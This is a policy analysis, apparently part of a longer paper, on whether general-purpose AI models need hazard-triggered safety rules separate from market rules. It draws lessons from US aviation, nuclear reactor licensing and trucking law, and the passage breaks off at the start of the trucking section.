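# Safety Regulation and Market Regulation of General-Purpose AI Models: What Each Should Cover

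## The question and the terms it uses

The question is whether the law should have two separate sets of rules for general-purpose AI models, with safety rules for anyone whose activity could seriously endanger the public and economic rules for those who supply AI commercially. General-purpose AI models are the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and they can write software, answer medical questions and help with laboratory work. In aviation, a rule that requires engine maintenance exists to prevent crashes, so it makes sense even for a private pilot who has never sold a ticket, while a cap on fares exists to protect customers from high prices and makes sense only where tickets are sold. Similarly, a company that sells access to an AI model has customers, prices and competitors like any other business. But a company, a government or a hobbyist can also run a model without selling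 anything, and the public could still be in danger if that model could help somebody shut down a power grid.

### Safety rules, economic rules, and rules that mix them

Safety regulation consists of rules meant to prevent injury, death or large-scale damage, whether or not the regulated activity is a business. Economic regulation consists of rules on entry, prices, terms of service, access and competition among sellers. Scholars mostly agree on how to define economic regulation. Windholz and Hodge, in *Conceptualising Social and Economic Regulation*, quote a 1997 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which says such rules "intervene directly in market decisions such as pricing, competition, market entry, or exit." Kenworthy (2025), in *Regulatory policy*, gives a similar list for the United States and dates economic regulation there to the late 1800s.

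American writers usually treat safety rules as part of social regulation, which also covers pollution and working conditions. Febrizio (2020), in *Regulators' Budget*, classifies federal agencies that deal with consumer safety, transportation, the workplace and the environment as social regulators, and those that deal with finance, particular industries and general business as economic regulators. The agency list in the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget* classifies the Federal Aviation Administration as a social regulator and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled airline fares and routes, as an economic one. It classifies the Surface Transportation Board, which oversees railway rates, as a social regulator, even though the board inherited that work from the Interstate Commerce Commission, which is listed as an economic regulator.

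Scholars disagree about what social regulation is for, and the disagreement bears on whom it should cover. Some of the scholars Windholz and Hodge survey see it as a way to repair damage caused by economic activity, such as polluted rivers and unsafe workplaces. On that view, there is no obvious reason for safety rules to cover a person who trades in nothing. Others see it as a way for a society to get outcomes it wants for their own sake, in which case it should make little difference whether a danger came from a firm. Windholz and Hodge hold that every regulation mixes economic and social values and should be labeled by whichever comes first. That is a sensible way to label a law, but it leaves open whom the law covers, because a law can put safety first and still apply only to sellers.

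A market-access rule is a condition that a product must meet before anyone may supply it. The European Union has such rules for toys, lifts, machinery, medical devices and many other goods, and its AI Act of 2024 largely follows the pattern. These rules may aim at safety, but supply is what triggers them. The Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "placing on the market" as the first supply of an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. A company that gives its model away as part of its business has therefore placed it on the market. Under EU product law generally, a hobbyist or charity that occasionally hands something out normally has not. The same is true of someone who makes a product for their own use, unless the particular law covers own use, as the laws on machinery and civil explosives do.

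This is why "market regulation" means different things in the United States and the EU. An American reader is likely to think of fares, entry permits and antitrust. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses the term for testing, documentation and risk management, describing the Act as "product safety-style market regulation" joined to protections for fundamental rights. "Market surveillance" can mislead too, because a European market surveillance authority checks whether goods are safe and lawful, whereas Americans mostly use the term for the policing of share trading. The Act itself combines market and safety aims. Its stated purpose, reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER I* page, is to improve the functioning of the EU's internal market while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

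### Aim, trigger, duties and enforcer

A lawmaker has to choose four things, and separating them clears up much of the confusion. The aim is the harm to prevent or the good to secure. The trigger is the fact that brings a person under the law, such as selling, possessing or operating a model, or exceeding a threshold. The duties are what that person must then do, and the enforcer is the body that checks. Earlier work already draws some of these distinctions. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) separates a regulation's objective from its target, the thing it governs. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, lists scope, requirements and institution as what a regime for the most capable models has to get right.

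EU toy law, for example, aims to keep children safe. Its duties include assessing toys against safety requirements and putting the CE mark on them, and national market surveillance authorities enforce it. It applies to toys supplied in the course of business, so it has a market trigger, meaning one that depends on commercial supply. A hazard trigger depends on danger to others, whether or not anyone sells anything.

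A market trigger works well for toys, because nearly every toy reaches its user through a business and a toy stored in a factory harms nobody. The law doesn't cover a parent who carves a toy at home, but that gap is of little concern. A market trigger works less well for things that can injure bystanders or do harm before their maker supplies them to anyone, because the rule then applies too late and misses some of the people who create the danger. A hazard trigger also has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, and the rule also applies to students and amateurs, who have no compliance department.

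The duties a regulation imposes do not show its aim either. A licence requirement for running a reactor keeps firms out of the business, much as an economic entry rule would, but its purpose is to prevent accidents. Windholz and Hodge likewise note that a government can use a tax credit or a levy to cut pollution, and official praise or pressure to attract investment. They also reject classifying regulation by the type of actor it covers, because governments regulate businesses for social ends and families for economic ones.

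### What a general-purpose model is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes general-purpose AI systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many kinds of task. A general-purpose model is the core of such a system, and developers can build it into many applications. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The distinction matters legally because the AI Act defines models and systems separately. Its category of "putting into service", which includes supply for a provider's own use, mentions only systems.

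Wang and colleagues attribute the models' generality to the training method. Developers hide words in a vast body of text and train the model to fill them in. To do this well across arbitrary subjects, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks it wasn't trained on. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, which record the strength of the connections inside the network. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

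The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine it with narrower datasets and rewards for good answers. They then integrate it into a system, deploy it and keep updating it. The resources needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

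A model can be deployed without being offered to customers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, uses "internal deployment" for cases where a provider develops a model or system and makes it available for use within the provider itself. Internal deployment can be permanent or a stage before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, and the published safety documents for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also describe use inside the company before launch. Internal uses range from personnel and legal tasks to research, and Pistillo worries most about the design and training of more capable successors. All of this can happen before a law triggered by market release applies.

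When a developer releases a model, it can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access over the internet, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot withdraw the downloaded copies, and other people can train the model further with far less effort than the original training took. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples generated by a leading model.

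Lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds to identify the strongest models. A compute threshold is a legal cutoff set at a certain number of training operations, each of which is a single calculation such as a multiplication. Article 51 of the AI Act uses 10^25, and several American laws use 10^26. If 10,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second, they would reach 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in a little under four months.

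*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, calls compute thresholds an "initial filter" for finding the models that need regulating, which seems right. They are easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computation it has used, but they are only a loose proxy for danger. Wang and colleagues argue that compute and model size are poor proxies for the harms that arise in particular applications, and that regulators should target uses and impacts. Technical change has added to the difficulty, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* concludes that the scope of regulation may therefore have to shift towards what models can do.

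The proposal to regulate uses would in principle cover a company's in-house research, but a regulator would have to know about that research to regulate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about internally deployed systems. A threshold at least requires the developer to identify itself.

### Five actors

The kinds of rule that could sensibly apply to an actor depend on whether it supplies AI commercially and whether its activities could seriously endanger the public. These two conditions combine in four ways, and five actors are enough to cover them all.

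| | Supplies AI commercially | Does not supply AI commercially |
|---|---|---|
| **Could seriously endanger the public** | Company selling a chatbot built on a highly capable model | Company using an unreleased, highly capable model in-house; government laboratory; hobbyist modifying a powerful open-weight model |
| **Could not** | Company selling a chatbot built on a modest model | University; hobbyist modifying a small open-weight model |

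A company selling a chatbot always belongs in the left-hand column, and its row depends on the underlying model. Economic rules on prices, terms or competition could apply to the company in either row, but safety rules with a hazard trigger would apply only in the upper row.

The company using an unreleased model in-house is hard to place. It is a business and may hope to earn a great deal from the work, but it is on the right because a market trigger depends on supply, and the company supplies the model to nobody. It has no customers for that model whom price or access rules could protect. If the model is as capable as the one its competitor sells, the danger to outsiders may be just as great, or greater if the company has not yet added the safeguards it would want before a public launch.

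A university sits in the lower row by default, mainly because a leading model costs more than a department can spend. Exceptions are more likely to be biology models than chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that predict the structure of many classes of molecule as general-purpose, and these usually need much less computation than the largest language models. A compute threshold designed for chatbots could therefore miss a hazardous biology model.

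A hobbyist can start from weights that cost someone else hundreds of millions of dollars. A safety regulator has no reason to worry about someone who tunes a small model to write limericks, but the same person, with similar equipment and perhaps no worse intentions, could strip the safeguards from a powerful model and post the result for anyone to use. Training compute is a bad guide to the risk, because the modification itself uses so little.

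A government laboratory sells nothing, but it may work on the same capabilities that worry everyone else, such as finding flaws in software that hospitals and banks rely on, often in secret. A hazard trigger would cover it on the same terms as a company unless lawmakers exempted it, which they often have national security reasons to do.

The case for separate safety rules rests largely on the upper right-hand cell, where a danger exists but there is no supply to trigger market rules. The strength of that case depends on how many real actors belong in the cell, which is hard to establish from outside. Outsiders can usually tell which column an actor is in, because selling is public. But the row depends on what a model can do and who has access to it, and for unreleased models the developer is often the only one who knows.

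## Aviation: safety law for every aircraft, economic law for airlines

Under American law, a person who flies a small plane for pleasure needs a pilot's certificate and an airworthy aircraft. An airline needs certificated pilots and airworthy aircraft too, and it also needs the federal government's permission to be in the business. These safety and economic requirements are in separate parts of one statute, and each depends on a term that Congress defined.

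### Air commerce and air transportation

The aviation definitions in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, distinguish "air transportation" from "air commerce". Air transportation is mainly the carriage of passengers or property "as a common carrier for compensation" between states or between the United States and another country. A common carrier is, roughly, a business that offers to carry anyone who will pay.

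Air commerce is much wider. It includes carriage for pay across state lines, whether or not the operator is a common carrier, and any interstate flight that furthers a business. It also includes every flight inside a federal airway (a designated corridor of airspace) and every flight that "directly affects, or may endanger safety in, foreign or interstate air commerce."

That last phrase is a hazard trigger. It covers the dentist's lunch trip because a light plane in the wrong place can bring down an airliner. The danger must still be to interstate or foreign flying, because Congress was relying on its constitutional power over commerce, but in practice this requirement excludes very little.

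Congress applied safety rules to civil aircraft and economic rules to air carriers, a narrower group. The U.S. Code's *General requirements* for aviation safety direct the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to "promote safe flight of civil aircraft in air commerce" by setting minimum standards for design, materials, inspection and repair. The economic rules are in a separate subpart. Its licensing chapter, the U.S. Code's *Air Carrier Certificates* (2011), begins by requiring air carriers to hold a certificate issued by the Secretary of Transportation to provide air transportation.

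Congress also gave officials different lists of things to consider under each subpart. In the U.S. Code's *Aviation Programs*, the economic list starts with safety as the highest priority and also covers low prices, competition and service to small towns. The safety list does not mention fares or competition. Until 1996 it told the FAA to regulate in the way that best promoted the development and safety of air commerce, but Congress then removed the words about development. Officials must therefore consider safety when they license airlines, but have no corresponding duty to consider ticket prices when they write maintenance rules.

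### One jet, four operators

Suppose that a light business jet makes the same trip from Nashville to Chicago under four different operators. The rules that apply are these:

| Operator | Safety rules | Economic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Private pilot with friends aboard | General operating rules (Part 91) | None |
| Company flying its own executives | Part 91, with extra provisions for jets | None |
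| Charter operator | Stricter rules (Part 135) | Registration and insurance |
| Airline with a published schedule | Stricter still (Part 121) | Proof of fitness, and insurance |

The "parts" are chapters of the FAA's regulations. The economic rules don't cover the private pilot because no common carrier is involved. They don't cover the company either, even though its flight serves its business. The company is aviation's nearest equivalent to one that uses a powerful AI model only in-house. The FAA lets such a company lend its jet and crew to someone else and charge for fuel, landing fees and a few other costs, plus a surcharge as large as the fuel bill, without treating it as a charter business.

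The charter operator is an air carrier, so in principle it needs the same economic certificate as an airline. But a rule from the Department of Transportation (2005) exempts "air taxi" operators that carry insurance and use aircraft with no more than 60 seats. They only have to register and pay an eight-dollar fee. An airline has to persuade the department that it is "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service. Because only American citizens can be air carriers, at least 75 percent of an airline's voting interest must also be in American hands, a requirement with no obvious connection to preventing accidents.

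Safety law covers all four operators, but its strictness depends on what they sell and to whom. The Code requires the head of the FAA, when writing a safety standard, to consider an air carrier's duty to provide "the highest possible degree of safety" and to classify the rule according to the differences between air transportation and other air commerce. Commercial status therefore raises the standard an operator must meet but does not decide whether safety law covers it.

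Having two regimes makes the law less clear. The department's economic categories (air taxi, commuter carrier, certificated carrier) do not match the FAA's safety categories. When the department revised its rule in 2005, the only commenter complained that the mismatch was extremely confusing to the industry. The department replied that the complaint was beyond the scope of that revision.

### How Congress separated the two

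Safety law came before economic law. The Federal Aviation Administration's short history of the agency traces federal regulation to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the Secretary of Commerce began to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce traffic rules. Aviation industry leaders had pressed for the law because they thought the airplane would never reach its commercial potential until the government improved safety. A safety rule can thus have a largely commercial motive even when it also applies to people who fly for fun.

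Economic control came twelve years later, when the U.S. Congress passed the *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938*. A separate title of the Act, "Air Carrier Economic Regulation", required airlines to have a "certificate of public convenience and necessity". The new Civil Aeronautics Authority could set fares and decide which routes each airline flew, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

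In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt divided authority over aviation between two bodies, and both had safety duties. According to *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector* (Navasarkian, 2022), the Civil Aeronautics Administration took air traffic control, certification and safety measures, while the Civil Aeronautics Board took economic regulation, safety rulemaking and accident investigation. The Board both fixed fares and wrote safety rules for the next 18 years.

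Safety problems that had little to do with selling tickets led Congress to change this. *Air Law*, a Michigan Law Review note on the new statute, recounts that experts had been urging an independent aviation agency since 1957, but that Congress acted only after several disasters. Two of them, within a month of each other in 1958, were collisions between military and civilian aircraft. That August, Congress passed a new Federal Aviation Act, *Public Law 85-726* (1958), which kept economic regulation in a separate title. According to editors' notes in the U.S. Code, the Civil Aeronautics Board was then responsible for economic issues and the FAA for safety issues. Proposals for an "FAA for AI" borrow the safety half of this arrangement.

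The board went on setting prices, routes and the number of flights between pairs of cities. It helped stabilise the industry after the war and brought air service to smaller towns, but its decisions became slow. Navasarkian cites Continental Airlines, which asked in the late 1960s to fly between Denver and San Diego and sued after eight years of regulatory obstacles. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1975 and concluded that the board's control of prices and entry was hurting passengers. That year the board ran trials that let small charter airlines compete with the established carriers and let American Airlines cut some fares by up to 45 percent.

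President Jimmy Carter signed U.S. Congress' *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (1978) that October. For domestic passenger flights, it scheduled the board's power over routes to end in December 1981 and its power over fares to end in January 1983. The board itself would close at the start of 1985. Other agencies took over the powers that Congress wanted to keep, with subsidies for small communities and the licensing of international routes going to the Department of Transportation, merger review to the Justice Department, and mail rates to the Postal Service. Congress also barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services, so that they could not replace the federal controls with their own.

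Safety law stayed as it was. Pilots still needed certificates, aircraft still needed inspections, and the FAA still ran air traffic control. Navasarkian cites some estimates that average ticket prices fell by 50 percent, though other things changed over the same years. Congress could repeal most of the economic law without rewriting the safety law, which would have been harder under the 1940 arrangement. This matters more than the fall in prices for the question of whether safety and economic rules can exist separately.

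Congress still considered the two related. The 1978 Act says that Congress intends deregulation to cause "no diminution of the high standard of safety", and it ordered the Secretary of Transportation to report every year on whether deregulation was affecting accidents, violations and the number of inspectors needed. The obvious worry was that airlines competing on price would spend less on maintenance and training. Separate laws can affect each other through the budgets of companies that must obey both.

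### Who counts as a common carrier

Because the stricter rules apply only to common carriers, operators have a reason to argue that they aren't common carriers. The leading example is *Woolsey v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1993), a decision by the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court about a pilot who flew musicians on tour.

Roger Woolsey was president of Prestige Touring, a small company that had at least 25 contracts with rock musicians in 1990. Wanting to expand into country music, he signed the singer Reba McEntire to a contract for a minimum number of flying hours a year. Prestige set aside an aircraft for her and painted her name on it. Woolsey wrote the contract as a "time sharing" lease, which private operators may use, so that the general rules in Part 91 would apply. After a different Prestige aircraft crashed with some of McEntire's employees aboard, her company stopped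 using Prestige. In July 1991 the FAA revoked Woolsey's commercial pilot certificate because he had flown 53 flights for pay without the training and tests that Part 135 required.

The statute doesn't define "common carrier", and neither did the regulations. Drawing on older cases, the court held that an operator is a common carrier if it holds itself out to the public, or to a definable segment of the public, as willing to carry people for hire indiscriminately. Prestige had advertised in a trade magazine and the yellow pages, and there was no evidence that it had ever turned away a musician who could pay. Woolsey's intentions and his label for the contract did not matter.

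Many of the cases defining a common carrier came from the Civil Aeronautics Board's economic work, and Woolsey also argued that they had lost their relevance once Congress abolished the board's controls. The court disagreed because judges had used one definition in both safety and economic cases, and repealing the economic rules had not changed its meaning. Safety and economic law therefore still share a concept that developed largely in economic cases, which makes them less independent than the layout of the Code suggests.

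Judge DeMoss dissented. He thought it unfair to take away a man's livelihood on the basis of a term that no regulation defined, and he argued that the majority had blurred the statute's distinction. The regulations recognise "commercial operators", who carry people for pay in air commerce without being air carriers. If letting customers know that you exist is enough to make you a common carrier, it is hard to see how anyone could run a business as a commercial operator. The majority answered that an operator becomes a common carrier only by showing a willingness to serve everyone, or everyone in a group. This answers the logical objection, but it would not have helped a pilot in 1990 work out which rules to follow.

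The FAA conceded that Part 91 would have governed these flights if Prestige had not advertised and solicited business. The court explained that members of the public have a right to expect the strictest safety tests from airlines that solicit their business. On this reasoning, the stricter tier exists mainly to protect passengers, who buy a seat from a stranger and cannot judge the pilot. The general rules protect people on the ground and in other aircraft, who have a claim to protection whether or not anyone has paid. An AI model might similarly harm both customers who rely on its answers and people who have never used it.

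Flight-sharing tested the same boundary. Private pilots may not normally fly passengers for pay, but the FAA has long let them split the costs of a flight with the people on board. Pilots used to find companions through airport bulletin boards, and in 2014 a company called Flytenow offered an online version. Pilots posted trips they planned to make, members asked to join, and the site divided the expenses. The FAA concluded that posting flights to the site's members amounted to holding out to the public, so the pilots needed commercial certification. A federal appeals court deferred to the FAA's interpretation, and Flytenow closed.

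Sargent and Seibler (2018) criticize that outcome in *Sharing the Skies*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They point out that the European regulator, with nearly identical cost-sharing rules, approved a similar company called Wingly, which had grown to 10,000 pilots and 150,000 users. They also argue that arranging a flight online instead of on a bulletin board does not meaningfully change its safety. The safety argument is persuasive for any single flight but less so for the total risk, because a successful website will put many more strangers into small planes, and Sargent and Seibler acknowledge that flying in these planes may be more dangerous than flying on an airline or perhaps even driving. General aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military, had 372 deaths in the United States in 2016.

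The transatlantic disagreement shows that almost identical rules can lead to different results depending on how a word like "public" is interpreted. The dispute was only about which tier of safety rules applied to cost-sharing pilots. Nobody in it proposed exempting them from safety rules altogether, and the American definition would not have allowed that.

### The exemption for hobby drones

For a few years Congress tried freeing one group of non-commercial flyers from most safety regulation. The Code defines an aircraft as "any contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air", which includes even a toy quadcopter. Model aircraft clubs had operated for decades under voluntary guidelines and feared that rules for commercial drones would apply to them too. In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress therefore barred the agency from making any new rule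 about model aircraft flown strictly for hobby or recreation. To qualify, the aircraft generally had to weigh no more than 55 pounds, and the flyer had to follow a community organisation's safety guidelines and keep out of the way of crewed aircraft. The FAA could still act against a hobbyist who endangered other traffic.

Cheap drones then became popular with people who had never belonged to a club, and pilots reported seeing more and more of them near their aircraft. In December 2015 the FAA ordered owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register and pay a five-dollar fee. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the registration requirement was a rule about model aircraft and that the 2012 law forbade it. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, noted that Congress could repeal the ban.

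Congress restored registration that December, in its annual defence bill, and repealed the 2012 exemption in October 2018. Recreational flyers now have to register any drone over 250 grams and pass a free online safety test. They must keep the drone in sight, stay below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace and get permission to fly near busy airports. The 2018 Act also added a chapter on unmanned aircraft to the aviation safety part of the U.S. Code.

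Under the exemption, the rules depended on why someone was flying. From August 2016, a photographer who filmed weddings with a drone needed a remote pilot certificate from the FAA, while a hobbyist could fly the same drone in the same place without one. The drone would do the same damage to an airliner in either case. The clubs had a reasonable case for the exemption, because their members had a good record and it made sense to treat them as careful people flying in low-risk places. That description stopped fitting the typical hobbyist once anyone could buy a capable drone in a shop.

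When Congress brought hobbyists back under regulation, it did not apply the commercial rules to them. They still don't need the certificate that professionals need, and clubs' guidelines still have a formal role. Here too, non-commercial operators face lighter requirements but are not exempt.

### Government aircraft

The largest remaining exemption is for government aircraft. The FAA must set safety standards for "civil aircraft", which the Code defines as all aircraft except "public" ones. Public aircraft include those that serve only the federal government, those that a state or city owns and operates, and military aircraft. A sheriff's department can therefore fly a helicopter that the FAA has never certified as airworthy.

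The exemption has limits. Under the Code, the FAA must regulate both civil and military operations in the navigable airspace and run a common traffic control system for both, which the collisions of 1958 had shown to be necessary. A charter company that carries troops on an ordinary commercial service has to follow the civil rules. A police or fire department's aircraft generally loses its public status if the department uses it commercially, so a market trigger within safety law brings governments back under the civil rules.

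Congress has in effect let governments judge whether their own aircraft are fit to fly, but not how those aircraft operate in shared airspace. The division is imperfect, since a badly maintained helicopter can crash into a house. Still, it suggests that a law could exempt a government AI laboratory's internal methods while covering dangers that spread outside the laboratory.

### What countries agreed on at Chicago

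International aviation law also separates safety from economics. In November 1944, delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago to plan postwar civil aviation. They agreed readily on the technical side. The resulting Convention on International Civil Aviation has articles on rules of the air, certificates of airworthiness and crew licences, and it created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to write detailed standards. Its airworthiness requirement applies to every civil aircraft engaged in international navigation, including private planes. It does not cover state aircraft, meaning those in military, customs or police service, but governments promise to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft.

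The countries could not agree on economic control. The United States had the strongest airlines and the most transport aircraft, and it wanted carriers to be free to compete. Britain, whose airlines the war had badly weakened, wanted an international body to allocate routes and flight frequencies. The convention left each country to decide which foreign airlines could run scheduled services to its territory. Few countries joined a side agreement for a general exchange of commercial traffic rights, and the United States soon withdrew from it. Governments instead negotiated in pairs, starting with a deal between the United States and Britain at Bermuda in 1946.

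The two subjects differ because every country gains if foreign aircraft overhead are airworthy and their pilots follow the same rules, whereas a route that one country's airline wins is often one that another's loses. American law still reflects this difference. Under the convention, the FAA may transfer its safety oversight of an aircraft to another country's regulator if that country meets its international safety obligations. For routes, the Code directs American negotiators to offer foreign airlines more access in exchange for "benefits of similar magnitude". When the Department of Transportation revised its air taxi rules in 2005, it checked them against ICAO's standards, as it does with any new rule, and found no ICAO standard on the subject.

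## Reactors, trucks and dangerous pathogens

Like a private plane, a reactor, a truck or a vial of plague bacteria can injure people who have never bought anything from its owner. American lawmakers have regulated the three differently. A reactor's owner needs a licence just to possess it, while a truck generally falls under federal safety rules only if it is used for business. A laboratory may fall under one set of rules because of the pathogens it holds, under another because it takes federal grants, or under neither.

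### Two classes of reactor licence

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies in, subject to licensing. The Act's licensing sections, codified in the U.S. Code as *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), forbid anyone in the United States to make, acquire, possess, use, import or export a reactor without a licence from what is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Owners need a licence even if they don't sell electricity, so the rule covers a university that runs a small reactor to train engineers and a company that builds one to test materials for its own use.

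Commerce matters next, when the NRC decides which licence applies. Section 103 of the Act covers reactors for industrial or commercial purposes. An applicant must show that its project will serve a useful purpose proportionate to the nuclear material it uses, and must be equipped to meet the NRC's safety standards. The licence lasts up to 40 years and is renewable. Section 104 covers reactors for medical therapy and research. For research reactors, Congress told the NRC to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" that would protect the public and national security while permitting "widespread and diverse research and development." Under either section, the NRC must refuse a licence that it thinks would endanger public health and safety.

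The lighter treatment of research reactors is easy to defend because they are small. The largest one under an NRC licence produces about 20 megawatts of heat, while a big power reactor produces more than 3,000. But Congress based the distinction on purpose, which is a good guide to danger only while research reactors stay smaller than commercial ones. With AI models the order is often reversed, because a developer's strongest model is usually one it is still studying and has not yet sold.

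The line between research and commercial reactors was also hard to draw. Before 1970, the government could issue a commercial licence only if it found that the type of reactor had "practical value". It licensed the early power plants as research and demonstration projects, so plants that supplied paying customers held research-class licences. In 1970, Congress dropped the practical-value test and required most later commercial plants to be licensed under section 103.

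Congress moved the line again in 2019 to encourage private investment in research reactors. Section 104, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, now lets a research licensee sell services and energy to others. Not counting income from research, education and training, those sales may recover no more than 75 percent of the reactor's annual costs, and sales of energy no more than 50 percent. A regulator can check a percentage more easily than a purpose, but the percentage reflects only the owner's accounts and not the reactor itself.

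### Competition review by a safety agency

The misclassification of the early power plants mattered because section 105 also required the nuclear regulator to review commercial licence applications for antitrust problems. The concern was that large utilities would use a technology developed at public expense to shut out smaller ones. The regulator had to send each application to the Attorney General, who had up to 180 days to give advice. It then had to decide whether the project would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws." If so, it could refuse the licence or attach conditions, after also considering factors such as the area's need for power. Research and medical reactors did not go through this review. Power plants with research-class licences also avoided it at first, but the 1970 law gave people who had already raised antitrust objections to those plants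 a right to a review.

Congress ended the antitrust review for any application filed on or after August 8, 2005. The antitrust laws still apply to nuclear operators. The NRC must still report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and it may suspend or revoke a licence if a court finds that the operator broke those laws in its licensed business. As with airline fares in 1978, Congress removed an economic control and left the safety licence in place. The nuclear example is weaker evidence than the airline one that economic and safety regulation can be separated easily, because no utility had applied to build a new reactor for more than twenty years and there was little left to review.

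### California's moratorium

States do most of the economic regulation of nuclear power. They were deciding which power plants were needed and what customers should pay long before the first reactor was built. When a congressman asked during the 1954 debate whether the new commission would have to judge the need for commercial reactors, Representative Cole replied that existing authorities regulated that, adding, "We do not touch that in any respect."

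California tested this division in 1976 by barring new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Utilities were keeping spent fuel in pools designed for short stays because the industry had expected to reprocess it. By the early 1980s about 8,000 metric tons had accumulated, and some reactors risked closing for lack of space. Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law overrode the moratorium. One of them, Pacific Gas and Electric, had spent at least 10 million dollars before filing its first notice with the state.

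In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants. Justice White wrote that Congress had given the federal government control of radiation safety and left the states to decide questions of need, reliability and cost. A state moratorium adopted for safety reasons would therefore have been invalid, so the case depended on whether California's reasons were economic.

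It was hard to say whether the moratorium addressed safety or economics, because nuclear waste raises both concerns. It can leak, and the lack of anywhere to put it can force reactors to shut and make their costs unpredictable. A California legislative committee had called the problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related." The utilities answered that the moratorium had grown out of Proposition 15, a ballot measure that mentioned harm to the state's land and people, and that the law did not take the cost of disposal into account. The Court accepted California's stated economic purpose. White thought it unwise to try to determine a whole legislature's true motive. He wrote that doing so would also be pointless, because California could have stopped each new plant separately by refusing it a certificate on economic grounds.

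Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed with the result but objected to the suggestion that a state could not ban new reactors over safety concerns. In his reading, the NRC decides how to build and run a nuclear plant safely, and the state decides whether to have one at all. He pointed out that the NRC does not compare the dangers of nuclear power with the risks and costs of the alternatives, so if states had to ignore those dangers, nobody would make the comparison. He would have upheld the moratorium even if fear of a core meltdown had motivated it.

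Blackmun was right that the majority's test is easy to satisfy on paper. A legislature can pass a ban that would be invalid if justified by radiation risk, as long as it cites costs instead. Courts have since made this harder by also looking at a law's effects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, federal law overrides a state law that rests on radiation safety or has a "direct and substantial" effect on the safe construction or operation of a plant. The same difficulty would arise for AI if Congress took over safety and left economic rules to the states. A state could describe a limit on powerful models as consumer protection, and judges would have to decide whether that was its real purpose.

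Federal control of safety rules did not prevent people from seeking compensation under state law after an accident. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.*, the father of a worker contaminated with plutonium had sued her employer under Oklahoma law. The Court held that federal law did not bar even punitive damages, because Congress had assumed that injured people could use state remedies.

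### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the NRC in 1974 to take over licensing and regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Development work went to a new energy research agency, whose functions passed to the Department of Energy in 1977. The U.S. Supreme Court described the motive for the split as an "evident desire of Congress to prevent safety from being compromised by promotional concerns", and Justice Blackmun cited Senate concerns, set out in a report, about a pro-nuclear bias in the regulator. Congress still supported the industry, and soon extended the law that limits companies' liability for nuclear accidents.

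This split separated safety from promotion, not from economic regulation. The old commission had never set electricity prices, and its conflict of interest came from wanting the industry to grow. The case for an independent safety agency therefore doesn't depend on whether the government also regulates prices or competition. A government that invests in AI companies, or wants its national champions to win, would have the same conflict even if it didn't regulate their prices.

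The federal government also runs its own reactors. Section 110 exempts the Defense Department from licensing, along with facilities that contractors build or run for the Atomic Energy Commission. Most of the commission's own reactors eventually passed to the Department of Energy, which supervises their safety itself. In 1974 Congress made a partial exception by requiring the NRC to license certain government demonstration reactors if they feed a utility's grid or are used to show that a design is suitable for commercial use.

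Congress removed the conflict of interest from civilian nuclear power but left it in place at the weapons plants, some of which badly contaminated their surroundings. In 1988 Congress created an outside board to review the Energy Department's defence facilities. The board can recommend changes but not order them. A similar body might be the most that lawmakers would accept for a secret government AI laboratory.

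### Trucks for hire and trucks for a firm's own goods

Trucking law has a different boundary. In the early 1930s the roads were crowded with small operators, many of whom could not pay when they lost a shipment or injured someone. Congress responded with the *Motor Carrier Act, 1935*, placing interstate trucks and buses under the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated the railways.

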